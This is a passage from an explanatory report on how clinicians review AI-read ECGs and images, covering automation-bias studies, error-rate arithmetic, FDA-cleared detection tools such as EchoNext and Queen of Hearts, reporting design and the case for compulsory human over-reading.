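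If ECG readers behave the same way, over-reading is better at catching false infarct diagnoses than missed infarcts. That would fit the findings at Cedars-Sinai, where physicians deleted far more infarct-related diagnoses than they added. However, the Nottingham experiment was small, and the researchers chose cases so that nearly half of the AI's answers would be wrong. Looking for a faint shadow in a breast image is also a different skill from judging a waveform.

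Experience gives reviewers some protection against the software's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They were shown suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct in the ten training cases, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

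| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The table therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and can't show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

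Despite these results, radiologists can still do better with AI overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading. Experiments with planted errors show what happens when the AI is wrong, while a trial in normal practice also includes the many cases in which it is right, and those can easily outweigh the errors. But a hospital that relies on readers to catch the AI's errors needs to know how well they do when it is wrong.

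### Deep-learning models and language models

No published trial appears to have tested how well clinicians catch errors when they sign ECG reports drafted by a deep-learning model or a language model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, but each leaves out an essential part of the task.

*Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* compared professionals with an ECG app on eight kinds of tracing. The app identified all eight, while the professionals recognised 60.5 percent of posterior STEMIs (infarcts in the back wall of the heart) and 38.2 percent of blockages in the left main coronary artery. The study tested the app and the professionals separately, so it doesn't show whether the professionals would have noticed the app's errors, though their low scores on those two conditions suggest that they often wouldn't have.

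Goutier, Dege and colleagues (2025) trained an ECG model on signals that people find difficult, then ran an online study of whether small changes in presentation, known as nudges, affect how much people rely on it. The effect depended on how difficult the task was and how accurate the AI was. Nobody in the study was responsible for a signed report. The largest recent trial of AI and ECGs had 15,965 patients. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, it measured whether warnings that a patient was at high risk of death reduced mortality, not whether doctors could find mistakes in a reading.

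Newer software may also explain its answers, and a wrong explanation can be persuasive. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, showed 44 cardiology residents and specialists 20 ECGs with a diagnosis and a written explanation. The readers thought that both came from an AI system, but a cardiologist had written the explanations. The diagnoses were right 70 percent of the time, and 40 percent of the explanations were wrong or partly irrelevant. Readers didn't rate the correct explanations significantly higher than the wrong ones, and those who rated the explanations highly changed their diagnoses more often. With only 44 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. (The ECG data in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), from 21 readers at the same hospital, appear to come from this experiment, so they are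 not an independent confirmation.)

For language models, the best evidence comes from written cases, not ECG sign-off. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult correct suggestions from GPT-4o, now an old model, and the other half could consult suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The physicians scored 84.9 percent with the correct suggestions and 73.3 percent with the flawed ones. NEJM Clinician, a medical digest, reports that about 70 percent of the physicians chose to consult the model, which means that many followed bad advice they were free to ignore.

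### When errors are rare

In all these experiments, the software was wrong far more often than a hospital would normally accept. Half of the single suggestions in Brno were wrong, as were 30 percent of those in Dratsch and colleagues' main mammography set. In practice, a reviewer may see dozens of correct readings for every wrong one.

If the software makes a real error on 2 percent of ECGs and reviewers catch half of these errors, 10,000 ECGs would produce 200 errors, and 100 of them would end up in signed reports. A reviewer would encounter an error once every 50 ECGs on average. If the errors occurred at random, about three in ten lists of 60 ECGs would contain none.

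The 2 percent is only an illustration, close to the Japanese figure for medical check-ups. The rough estimate for Cedars-Sinai is 12 percent, and Kraik and colleagues found a rate of 39.5 percent, including minor errors, in Polish patients with heart complaints.

| Software's error rate | Errors in 10,000 ECGs | Errors signed if reviewers catch half | How often a reviewer meets one |
|---|---|---|---|
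| 2% | 200 | 100 | Once in 50 ECGs |
| 12% | 1,200 | 600 | Once in about 8 |
| 39.5% | 3,950 | 1,975 | Once in about 2.5 |

At the 2 percent rate, a reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects one ECG in 100 and could reasonably conclude that the software is 99 percent accurate. A reviewer who catches a tenth of them corrects one in 500 and would think it was 99.8 percent accurate. Reading less carefully therefore makes the software seem more accurate, which gives the reviewer less reason to read carefully. This impression persists unless reviewers learn about the errors they missed, which in most departments probably happens only after a patient has been harmed.

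People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. If the same is true of ECG readers, experiments with many planted errors overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. Experiments could also understate it, because a cardiologist who knows the patient's history and is responsible for the result may try harder than a volunteer. Sánchez concludes that the mammography experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but can't be used to determine how large the effect is in routine screening. The same caution applies to experiments on ECG review.

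Better software makes it harder for reviewers to catch errors. A model like the one that outperformed GE's program at the Mayo Clinic would make fewer errors, which is good for patients, but reviewers would get less practice at spotting them.

### Reading the ECG first

Hiding the software's answer until reviewers have written their own should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But the experiments don't show that it makes the final readings more accurate.

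In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found that 44 ECG readers were more accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start.

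Relying on the simulated AI improved the readers' scores because it was right 70 percent of the time, well above their own average. Seeing the AI's answer first can raise average accuracy and still leave more of the software's errors uncorrected. The balance might well be different for a cardiologist who reads better than the program.

Trials with language models have found little difference between clinicians who see the AI's analysis first and those who reason through the case first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 percent when they wrote their own first, compared with 75 percent using ordinary reference sources. The three-point difference was not significant, but the trial was designed to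 detect only a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percent better. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that physicians who used the AI while they reasoned did about as well as those who reasoned first, and sometimes better.

Everett and colleagues also found that when the clinicians went first, the AI had access to their answers and often repeated them in its supposedly independent analysis. The analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of the sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An ECG system can avoid this because the software finishes its reading before any doctor opens the tracing. The system only has to hide the reading at first and leave it unchanged afterwards.

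Reviewers who form their own judgement first may still change it after seeing the software's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, wrong AI advice led experts to abandon a correct first judgement in 7 percent of cases. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to worsen their effect on performance.

Having clinicians read some ECGs blind is still useful, because the audit trail would then contain the clinician's own reading, the software's reading and the final report. The hospital could see whether the clinician adopted the software's reading or overruled it, and whether that improved the report. Reading every tracing blind would probably lose much of the 28 percent time saving, but reading a few in each list blind would take little extra time.

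### Several suggestions, training and accountability

Showing the fellows in Brno four possible diagnoses instead of one worked well, with an odds ratio of 4.43. Novotny and colleagues suggest that having to choose makes readers think more deliberately. But the right answer was always among the four, so a fellow guessing at random would have scored 25 percent. The four-suggestion phase also came last, after the fellows had read every ECG twice. The experiment didn't test what happens when the right answer is missing, as it sometimes is with real software. A reader given four explanations for the woman's small Q waves, for example, would have had no reminder to check her QT interval.

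Training alone seems unlikely to be enough, since 20 hours of it did not protect the physicians who received flawed advice from GPT-4o. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The last suggestion is an argument for the signature, because a doctor whose name is on the report has a reason to check it. However, his mammography experiment tested none of the three, and feeling accountable does little to help a doctor who has ten seconds per tracing.

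### Test cases and second reads

A hospital could plant known misreadings in a cardiologist's list to measure what share of the software's errors its reviewers catch, as well as to test compliance with the oversight rules. If the software misreads one ECG in 50, adding one planted error for every 50 real ECGs would roughly double the number of errors the reviewer sees, which might also keep them alert. No trial appears to have tested this for ECG sign-off, so the effect on alertness is a guess.

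Measuring one cardiologist's catch rate precisely would take a long time. If a cardiologist caught 10 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. Catching 50 of 100 would narrow the range to about 40 to 60 percent, but at one planted case per 50 real ones, that would take 5,000 real ECGs. A department could get a useful figure for all its readers combined much sooner. It would also have to make sure that no planted reading entered a real patient's record.

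Second reads of a sample are simpler to organise and examine real reports, but they catch few errors. If a second cardiologist re-read 5 percent of the 10,000 ECGs in the earlier example, the sample would contain about five of the 100 signed errors. That is enough to show a hospital that errors are getting through, but the other 95 would remain in the records. The hospital could catch more by choosing the kinds of ECG its software often misreads, such as paced rhythms. Asking the first readers which reports they felt unsure about would help much less, given that the Brno fellows' confidence only weakly matched their accuracy.

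The second cardiologist should read the ECG without seeing the software's reading or the signed report. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. So a colleague's signature under "normal ECG" could mislead the second cardiologist, just as the software's printout may have misled the first.

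## Approving findings that no reader can see in the tracing

Deep-learning models can report hidden-condition findings from an ECG, such as "probable weak pumping" or "signs of pulmonary hypertension" (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs). A cardiologist who studies the same tracing for ten minutes still can't reliably tell whether these findings are right, whereas a second reader can correct a false "atrial fibrillation" by looking at the tracing.

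Approving an AI finding that no reader can see in the tracing is like accepting a laboratory result. A doctor who signs off a potassium level hasn't measured it, but has seen the number and must decide what to do about it. One Stockholm physician told Allgårdh and colleagues that an AI output "must function like a laboratory result", which arrives in the doctor's inbox and doesn't count until the doctor has weighed it against the other clinical information and signed it. Another wanted firmer evidence for atrial fibrillation, but thought the result alone might be enough for other findings, as it is for CRP, a blood marker of inflammation. None of the 12 physicians had used such software, so these were expectations.

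The comparison with laboratory tests has a limit. A doctor who doubts a potassium result can send another sample, but makers of AI tools that detect conditions no reader can see in the tracing warn against repeating the test soon afterwards. A doctor who doubts one of these AI findings needs a different test to check it.

### Three tools cleared in 2026

In March 2026 the FDA cleared Anumana's tool for detecting pulmonary hypertension. In June it cleared Pathwai's EchoNext, which looks for structural heart disease (faults in the heart's valves, walls or chambers), and in August it cleared Tempus ECG-PH, another tool for pulmonary hypertension. In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag.

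| | EchoNext | Anumana | Tempus ECG-PH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended patients | Adults | Adults with breathlessness | Aged 40 or over, with cardiovascular symptoms and no known pulmonary hypertension |
| Not for | Patients with pacemakers | Patients with pacemakers or paced rhythms | Paced rhythms |
| Sensitivity | 73.7% | 73.0% | 87.9% |
| Specificity | 75.2% | 74.4% | 71.5% |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 61.6% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
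| Assumed or observed share of ill patients | 34.8% | 4.36% | 5.6% |

Tempus's 87.9 percent sensitivity excludes milder cases. It covers patients with an average lung-artery pressure of at least 25 mmHg, or clear signs on ultrasound, although the tool is meant to detect anything above 20. With the milder cases included, sensitivity was 82.7 percent.

All three makers say their tool doesn't replace the usual tests. Tempus also warns doctors not to start treatment because of a positive result, and not to perform right heart catheterisation (passing a thin tube into the heart to measure pressure) on the basis of that result alone.

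### Cardiologists against EchoNext

NewYork-Presbyterian, whose researchers helped to develop EchoNext, compared it with 13 cardiologists. The cardiologists completed 3,200 ECG reviews, half with the AI's help. EchoNext scored 77 percent, and the unaided cardiologists scored 64 percent. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* describes the sample as 3,200 ECGs, but several cardiologists may have reviewed the same ECG.

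It's also unclear what the percentages measure. The hospital presents them as the share of structural heart problems found, while Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* treats them as accuracy, the share of all answers that were correct. Accuracy seems more likely, since a cardiologist could find 100 percent of the disease by flagging every patient.

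The cleared product may not match these figures. According to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease*, the original study counted both fluid around the heart and heart walls at least 1.3 centimetres thick as structural disease. Pathwai's submission to the FDA has no label for the fluid and counts only severe thickening.

When the cardiologists could see EchoNext's score, their accuracy rose to only 69 percent. If they had always followed the model, they would have reached 77 percent, so departing from it made their answers worse on average. This is the opposite of automation bias. AJMC (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the result "warrants further exploration".

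A doctor who has examined the patient may do better than a cardiologist in a survey, because symptoms and earlier tests add information that the ECG lacks. But a doctor's inability to see a finding in the tracing is a poor reason to reject it if cardiologists can't reliably see it either.

### What a positive result means

Suppose 10,000 adults with breathlessness have an ECG and Anumana's tool analyses all of them. Anumana estimates that 4.36 percent of such patients have pulmonary hypertension, which makes 436 people. With a sensitivity of 73.0 percent and a specificity of 74.4 percent, the results are:

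| | Pulmonary hypertension | No pulmonary hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 318 | 2,448 | 2,766 |
| Not flagged | 118 | 7,116 | 7,234 |
| Total | 436 | 9,564 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged patient has the disease is 318 ÷ 2,766, or 11.5 percent. For any prevalence p, the general formula is:

chance = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

So a positive result raises the chance of disease from about one in 23 to about one in nine. A negative result lowers it to 1.6 percent, but the tool missed 118 of the 436 ill patients. A doctor who strongly suspects the disease should investigate regardless of the software's result, as Anumana itself advises.

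The share of flagged patients who have the disease depends heavily on who is tested. Hodson (2026), in a trade report on the Tempus tool, says roughly 1 percent of the population has pulmonary hypertension. If a hospital used Anumana's tool on a group with that prevalence and the tool stayed as accurate, only 2.8 percent of flagged patients would have the disease.

EchoNext's much better figure of 61.6 percent comes from patients who all had a heart ultrasound within 30 days of the ECG, usually because a doctor had a reason to order one. More than a third of them had structural disease. Even in this group, only 11.8 percent of the patients EchoNext flagged for aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) had at least a moderate case. A signed report that simply stated "aortic stenosis" would be wrong for nearly nine in ten of the flagged patients.

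A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth having, because ultrasound is harmless and some of these diseases are treatable. TechTarget describes a man sent home from an emergency department in February 2025 with an asthma diagnosis. EchoNext later flagged his ECG, an ultrasound showed a weakened heart, and he eventually had a successful transplant. One case can't show how often this happens. Medical Dialogues reports a larger test, in which researchers ran EchoNext silently on the ECGs of more than 84,000 patients who had never had heart imaging. They estimated that it could have flagged nearly 2,000 missed cases, but because nobody acted on those flags, the test couldn't show whether the patients would have benefited.

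### What the clinician can still check

The clinician can't verify the finding but can check whether the software should have produced one, starting with the recording. Anumana's tool returns "Error" if the signal is too noisy, but a clean recording with two swapped electrodes might pass, and so would a good recording filed under the wrong patient.

The type of recording matters too. Anumana excludes ECGs with synthesised leads, so its tool shouldn't analyse the 12-lead sheet from AliveCor's Kardia 12L.

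For Tempus, the clinician also needs to know the patient's age, symptoms and history. Anumana and Pathwai exclude anyone with a pacemaker, but the tracing may not reveal a pacemaker that isn't firing. Even when it is firing, older ECG software often misses the pulses, so a hospital that relied on the printed rhythm to exclude these patients would miss some of them.

The clinician should also know which patients the tool is more likely to miss. Anumana's tool detected 76.7 percent of cases in patients with a body mass index below 30 but 64.2 percent in those at 35 or above, so a negative result is less reassuring in patients with a very high body mass index.

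Finally, the clinician can check whether a recent ultrasound already confirms or rules out the flagged finding, whether somebody has ordered a new one, and whether the patient had it. This is probably the most useful check, since the flag doesn't help the patient without follow-up.

### From flag to ultrasound

In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) works through an example for weak pumping of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. In July 2025, FDA cleared Anumana's algorithm for detecting this condition, which is indicated by a low ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat).

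Before using such a tool, Ngwu's hospital would test it on suitable patients with its own ECG equipment and work out how many ultrasounds it would take to find one case. It would also name a clinician responsible for the service, who would track software versions and have the authority to suspend the tool.

When the software flags a patient, the result goes to the clinician who ordered the ECG or to a results team, with a recommendation to review the patient and order an ultrasound if appropriate. Written instructions cover how urgent the review is and what to do if recent imaging or another explanation is available. Nobody diagnoses heart failure or starts treating it based on the flag alone. The hospital tracks how many ultrasounds confirm the finding and how long patients wait.

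This is one doctor's proposal, and Ngwu hasn't tested it. But the advice not to start without enough capacity for confirmatory tests seems sound. In the pulmonary hypertension example, the hospital would need 8.7 ultrasounds to find each true case, or 2,766 in total if every flagged patient had one. That is more than Harlem Hospital performed in a year when it left thousands unread.

### Report, separate result or message

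The FDA classes all three tools as "notification software". Their makers rely on other companies' systems to display the findings, so the hospital has some choice about where they appear.

Putting the AI's flag in the signed ECG report keeps it with the tracing, where later doctors are likely to see it. But the cardiologist's signature would then cover both "atrial fibrillation", which the cardiologist checked, and "pulmonary hypertension", which no one could have checked from the tracing. A general practitioner reading the report can't tell which finding was checked. A developer who later trained a model on the archive might take the flag for a cardiologist's diagnosis.

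Rewording the finding can solve part of this problem. A cardiologist can't verify "pulmonary hypertension" from an ECG, so the report could instead read "software flagged possible pulmonary hypertension; not confirmable from this tracing", which the cardiologist can verify.

Reporting the software's finding as a separate result seems better. That result can include the software version, the name of the doctor who acknowledged it, and the chance that a flagged patient has the disease. It is also a more sensible way to handle false alarms. If the ultrasound is normal, the ECG report needs no correction, because the software did produce the flag and the ultrasound has resolved it.

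A separate result may go unopened. The man with supposed asthma had already gone home when EchoNext flagged his ECG, so a new entry in his chart would have done little unless somebody noticed it. A message to a named clinician deals with this, but a message alone is easy to dismiss and may not stay in the medical record. The safest arrangement is probably a separate result plus a message, with at most a one-line reference in the ECG report.

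Some findings may bypass the hospital's system. Pathwai plans to offer EchoNext through OpenEvidence, a free service that nearly two-thirds of American physicians use, according to TechTarget. If a doctor runs an ECG through it, the result might reach the patient's chart only if the doctor copies it in, and the hospital may never have approved the tool.

### Declining to act

A clinician can have good reasons not to order an ultrasound. The patient may have had one last month, fall outside the AI's intended use, or be too ill to benefit. Ngwu recommends that the hospital decide in advance when clinicians must give a reason for overriding a flag, and require more documentation when the risk is higher.

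A useful note can be short: "Pulmonary hypertension flag seen. Ultrasound three weeks ago showed normal pressures and symptoms unchanged. No new test; review if breathlessness worsens." It shows that the doctor saw the flag, why they decided against a test, and what would change their mind. "Disagree with AI" explains neither the decision nor what would change it, and it suggests that the doctor tried to verify the finding from the tracing.

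The patient may need an explanation too. EchoNext's intended use covers any adult without a pacemaker, so somebody who had an ECG before a knee operation could learn that they might have a faulty valve. Allgårdh and colleagues argue that the duty to tell patients about such a finding should depend on how valid and important it is and whether anyone can act on it. They want hospitals to decide in advance who tells the patient and whether patients can decline some kinds of prediction. The case for telling a patient about a possible valve fault is strong, since an ultrasound can confirm it and surgeons can often treat it.

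### What the payments reward

Medicare reportedly pays hospital outpatient departments about $136 for an AI assessment of an ECG in 2026, roughly 16 times the $8.35 that a physician receives for reading the tracing. The comparison is imperfect because the hospital's payment covers a service that includes the software, while the physician's covers the reading.

If the $136 applied to the pulmonary hypertension example, 10,000 assessments would cost $1.36 million, or about $4,300 for each correctly flagged patient, excluding ultrasounds. That might still be good value if early treatment helps enough of them. But a payment for each assessment rewards the hospital for running the software, even if no one follows up the result. It also encourages the hospital to test more people, including those at low risk, among whom a larger share of the flags will be false.

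## The case for a compulsory human reader, and its exceptions

Most rules on ECG software assume that a qualified person should read every ECG the software has read. The argument for this has four premises:

- The software makes errors that a licensed reader would notice.
- A reader who has seen the software's answer still notices them.
- The review comes before the error harms the patient.
- Somebody must answer for the result.

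### What each premise has against it

Cardiologists at the Mayo Clinic clearly improved on the older GE program's readings, so a compulsory reader made sense for that software. Newer software may be more accurate than the person checking it, in which case requiring that person's approval seems odd. In an early test, Queen of Hearts, a deep-learning model designed to detect heart attacks caused by a blocked coronary artery, found 80.6 percent of them, while ECG specialists found 73.0 percent, according to *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*.

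But the software and the specialists may miss different patients. The software missed 19.4 percent of the blocked arteries and the specialists missed 27.0 percent. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.194 × 0.270, or 5.2 percent. If the specialists missed every case that the software missed, a second reading would add nothing, and both would miss 19.4 percent. The true figure is presumably in between. Acting whenever either flagged a patient would also increase false alarms. The software wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of patients without a blocked artery and the specialists 4.3 percent, so if those errors were unrelated too, about 10 percent of these patients would be wrongly flagged.

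That calculation assumes that the specialist reads the ECG independently, but a doctor signing a report usually has the software's answer on the screen. In the Brno experiment, fellows accepted between three and four in ten of the wrong suggestions and rejected the rest, so sign-off is useful but much weaker than a second opinion. A check that catches half of the errors is worth having if it is cheap. It is dangerous when a hospital buys software or plans its staffing as if the check caught nearly all of them.

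Timing is a more serious problem. In the invented case, the emergency doctor acted more than seven hours before the cardiologist signed. A late review can still prevent harm that builds up slowly, for example by stopping a blood thinner prescribed because of a false reading of atrial fibrillation. It can do very little for heart muscle that died overnight. Only the person at the bedside can read the ECG early enough to help save that muscle, and that person often isn't the one who signs the report.

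It is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for an error they had no realistic chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. The maker or the hospital could be held responsible instead, and both have more power to fix the software. But patients also need a clinician who can weigh the reading against their symptoms, correct the report and ring the ward. That is a good reason to put a named clinician in charge of each result, but a weaker reason to make that clinician re-read every tracing.

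### Emergencies: who acts before the report

In September 2026, the Slovak company Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the FDA had authorised Queen of Hearts through the De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The device is meant to alert clinicians when an ECG suggests a heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The software is meant to catch more than the classic STEMI. Cardiologists call any heart attack from a blocked artery an occlusion myocardial infarction. Some patients who have one show ECG changes too subtle to meet the official thresholds for ST elevation, and they may wait hours for treatment. An angiogram, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, shows whether an artery is blocked, but it requires a team in a catheterisation laboratory, who have to be called in at night.

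Researchers have mostly tested the software on stored ECGs, comparing its answers with what angiograms and blood tests later showed.

| Patients | Heart attacks the software found | Found by other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2,222 in the early test | 80.6% | ECG specialists 73.0%; STEMI criteria 32.5% |
| 1,032 for whom three US centres had called in the team | 92% | Standard triage 71% |
| 304 for whom a Houston hospital had called in the team | 89.2% | STEMI criteria 68.3% |
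| 24,511 with chest pain in Swedish emergency departments | 52% | STEMI criteria 23%; Glasgow program 32% |

The American results are the best known. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) reports that 601 of 1,032 patients had a STEMI. The AI software identified 553 of them from the first ECG, and standard triage identified 427. The reported false positive rate was 7.9 percent for the software and 41.8 percent for triage.

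That comparison probably overstates the software's advantage. The 41.8 percent is the share of the 1,032 patients who turned out not to have STEMI. Cardiovascular Business' *AI dramatically improves the detection of severe heart attacks* gives specificities of 81 percent for the software and 29 percent for triage. If both refer to the first ECG, the software wrongly flagged about 82 of the 431 patients without a STEMI and triage wrongly flagged about 306. Those are 7.9 and 29.7 percent of all 1,032 patients, so the reduction would be closer to fourfold, which is still a large improvement.

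A bigger limitation is that the American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025) describes only patients for whom the catheterisation team had already been called, so somebody already suspected a heart attack. The Swedish study, *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, instead took consecutive patients with chest pain, excluding those whom ambulances had taken straight to a coronary care unit. Only 467 of the 24,511, or 1.9 percent, had a blocked artery. The software found more than twice as many of them as the STEMI criteria did, and about half of its alerts were right. But it missed roughly 224 of the 467, so a doctor who ruled out a blocked artery because there was no alert would miss almost half of the patients who most needed treatment.

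In the Houston study, *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025), 118 of 304 calls to the team were false alarms. The software correctly rejected 86 of these, but it also rejected about 20 of the 186 calls for patients who had a blocked artery. A hospital that cancelled the team whenever the software rejected a call would have avoided 86 unnecessary responses but delayed treatment for about 20 people with a heart attack.

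Suppose an ambulance crew records an ECG at 03:00 and the software flags a blocked artery. The crew looks at the tracing and the patient, then sends the ECG ahead. An emergency doctor or on-call cardiologist decides to summon the team, and the artery is open by 04:15. Several people have used their judgement, but the compulsory over-read plays no part in the treatment because the hospital's ECG reader doesn't sign the final report until 09:30.

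The European manual, Powerful Medical's *OMI AI ECG Model Instructions for Use* (2025), has the same tension. It describes the output as "advice only" for professionals trained to interpret ECGs, but also says a positive result should prompt them to speed up the patient's care, which may include preparing to open the artery. The manual gives a sensitivity of 73.9 percent and warns that the software may miss more cases in Black patients and in those with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that hides infarcts. Staff need to know this before they use the tool, because they can't look it up while treating a patient in the middle of the night.

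A sensible exception for emergencies would therefore apply only to alerts. Staff could go to the patient before anyone has confirmed the reading, because a false alarm mostly means some lost sleep and, at worst, an unnecessary angiogram. A person should always make the decision to send a patient away, even when there is no alert.

No one yet knows whether the alerts help patients live longer. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model*, another study of stored ECGs, cautions that its results are not definitive evidence of better outcomes. A large Turkish trial, DIFOCCULT-3, is meant to provide that evidence. According to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, the trial's main measure is deaths and readmissions within a year, and results are due in 2026.

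In *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, Aslanger and Aggul (2026) have so far reported on a subgroup of 4,089 patients without clear ST elevation. Cardiologists who actively looked for blocked arteries found 63.7 percent of them, while the guideline criteria for high-risk patients found about 7 percent. Those cardiologists used the AI together with bedside ultrasound and their own judgement, so the trial can't show how much the software contributed. Some of the published percentages also don't match the counts beside them.

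### Ambulatory monitoring: removing the technician

A two-week ECG recording contains more than a million heartbeats, and no physician reads them all. Software marks possible abnormal rhythms, a technician reviews the recording and selects episodes, and a physician reads the selection and signs the report. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a deep-learning model called DeepRhythmAI could do the technician's part.

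The researchers had the model analyse 14,606 American recordings, averaging 14 days, that 167 certified technicians had already analysed as part of patients' care. They then sampled 5,235 events that the model or the technicians had marked, 2,236 of them as critical arrhythmias, and had panels of three experts judge each event without knowing its source. Critical arrhythmias included atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds, pauses of at least 3.5 seconds and ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm from the ventricles) lasting at least ten seconds.

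| | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Critical arrhythmias found | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |
| Ventricular tachycardia alarms that were correct | 27.2% | 67.7% |

The technicians were about 14 times as likely as the model to miss a critical arrhythmia. Johnson and colleagues also write that the model would lead to 17 times fewer missed diagnoses, but that figure comes from a secondary analysis that doesn't count confusing one critical arrhythmia with another as a miss. In a similar analysis, the false-alarm rates were equivalent to one false alarm in every six recordings for the model and one in every 14 for the technicians.

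The sample could not include arrhythmias that both the model and the technicians missed, so both may have missed more than was counted. The technicians also worked with an older, rule-based program. Nobody tested how well they would have done using DeepRhythmAI's markings, although having technicians use them is the obvious alternative to replacing the technicians.

The model's maker, Medicalgorithmics, supplied the technology, prepared the data, carried out statistical analyses and paid consulting fees to Johnson, the lead researcher. Its employees also wrote the program that selected the events. Johnson designed the study before receiving the fees, according to the paper, and the steering committee had no company employees. These ties can't easily explain such a large gap in missed diagnoses, but a repeat by an independent group would be welcome.

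Under the proposal, a physician would still confirm the episodes that the model selected, but no person would look at most of the recording. The physician could reject false ventricular tachycardias, of which there would be many, but could not find any that the model missed. Patients would still be better off if the results hold, because the human step being removed missed far more than the model did. This is the strongest published case for dropping a human reader from part of ECG work.

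FDA has not clearly endorsed dropping the technician. Innolitics' *DeepRhythmAI* (2025), a copy of the clearance from December 2025, states that qualified professionals should "review and confirm the analytic result" and that the output is not the sole means of diagnosis. It also refers to display software that ECG technicians use. The company supported its application with tests on stored recordings, not a trial of the new workflow.

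American payers also care who the technician is. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cardiac Monitoring Companies to Pay More than $44.8 Million*, the heart-monitoring company CardioNet and its parent BioTelemetry agreed in 2022 to pay $44,875,000 to settle allegations that they had billed Medicare and other federal programmes for tests that technicians in India had partly carried out. Federal law doesn't allow payment for services outside the United States. Fewer than 3 percent of the more than 450 technicians in India who reviewed Medicare patients' data for one kind of test allegedly had the recognised certificate. The companies settled without a court finding them liable.

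The government also alleged that the company diverted recordings to India when its American reviewers fell behind. A rule that requires a human reader creates a queue, which gives companies a reason to look for cheaper reviewers. The press release doesn't mention how many readings were wrong. The dispute was about where the reviewers worked and what certificates they held. A company could meet both requirements with technicians who miss a fifth of critical arrhythmias, as the certified technicians in the DeepRhythmAI study did.

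### ECGs that the software calls normal

Human review is most tempting to skip when the AI reads an ECG as normal, because such readings are common and mostly right. In a busy emergency department, staff interrupt a doctor to look at each new ECG, which can lead the doctor to make a mistake with another patient.

For *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017) collected 855 ECGs from patients arriving at a North Carolina emergency department. GE's program classified 222 of them as normal, and a cardiologist disagreed on 13 of those. The researchers showed the 13 to two emergency doctors, one of whom would have given one patient a bed immediately. A doctor who took 20 seconds per ECG would spend 74 minutes reading all 222 to find that patient.

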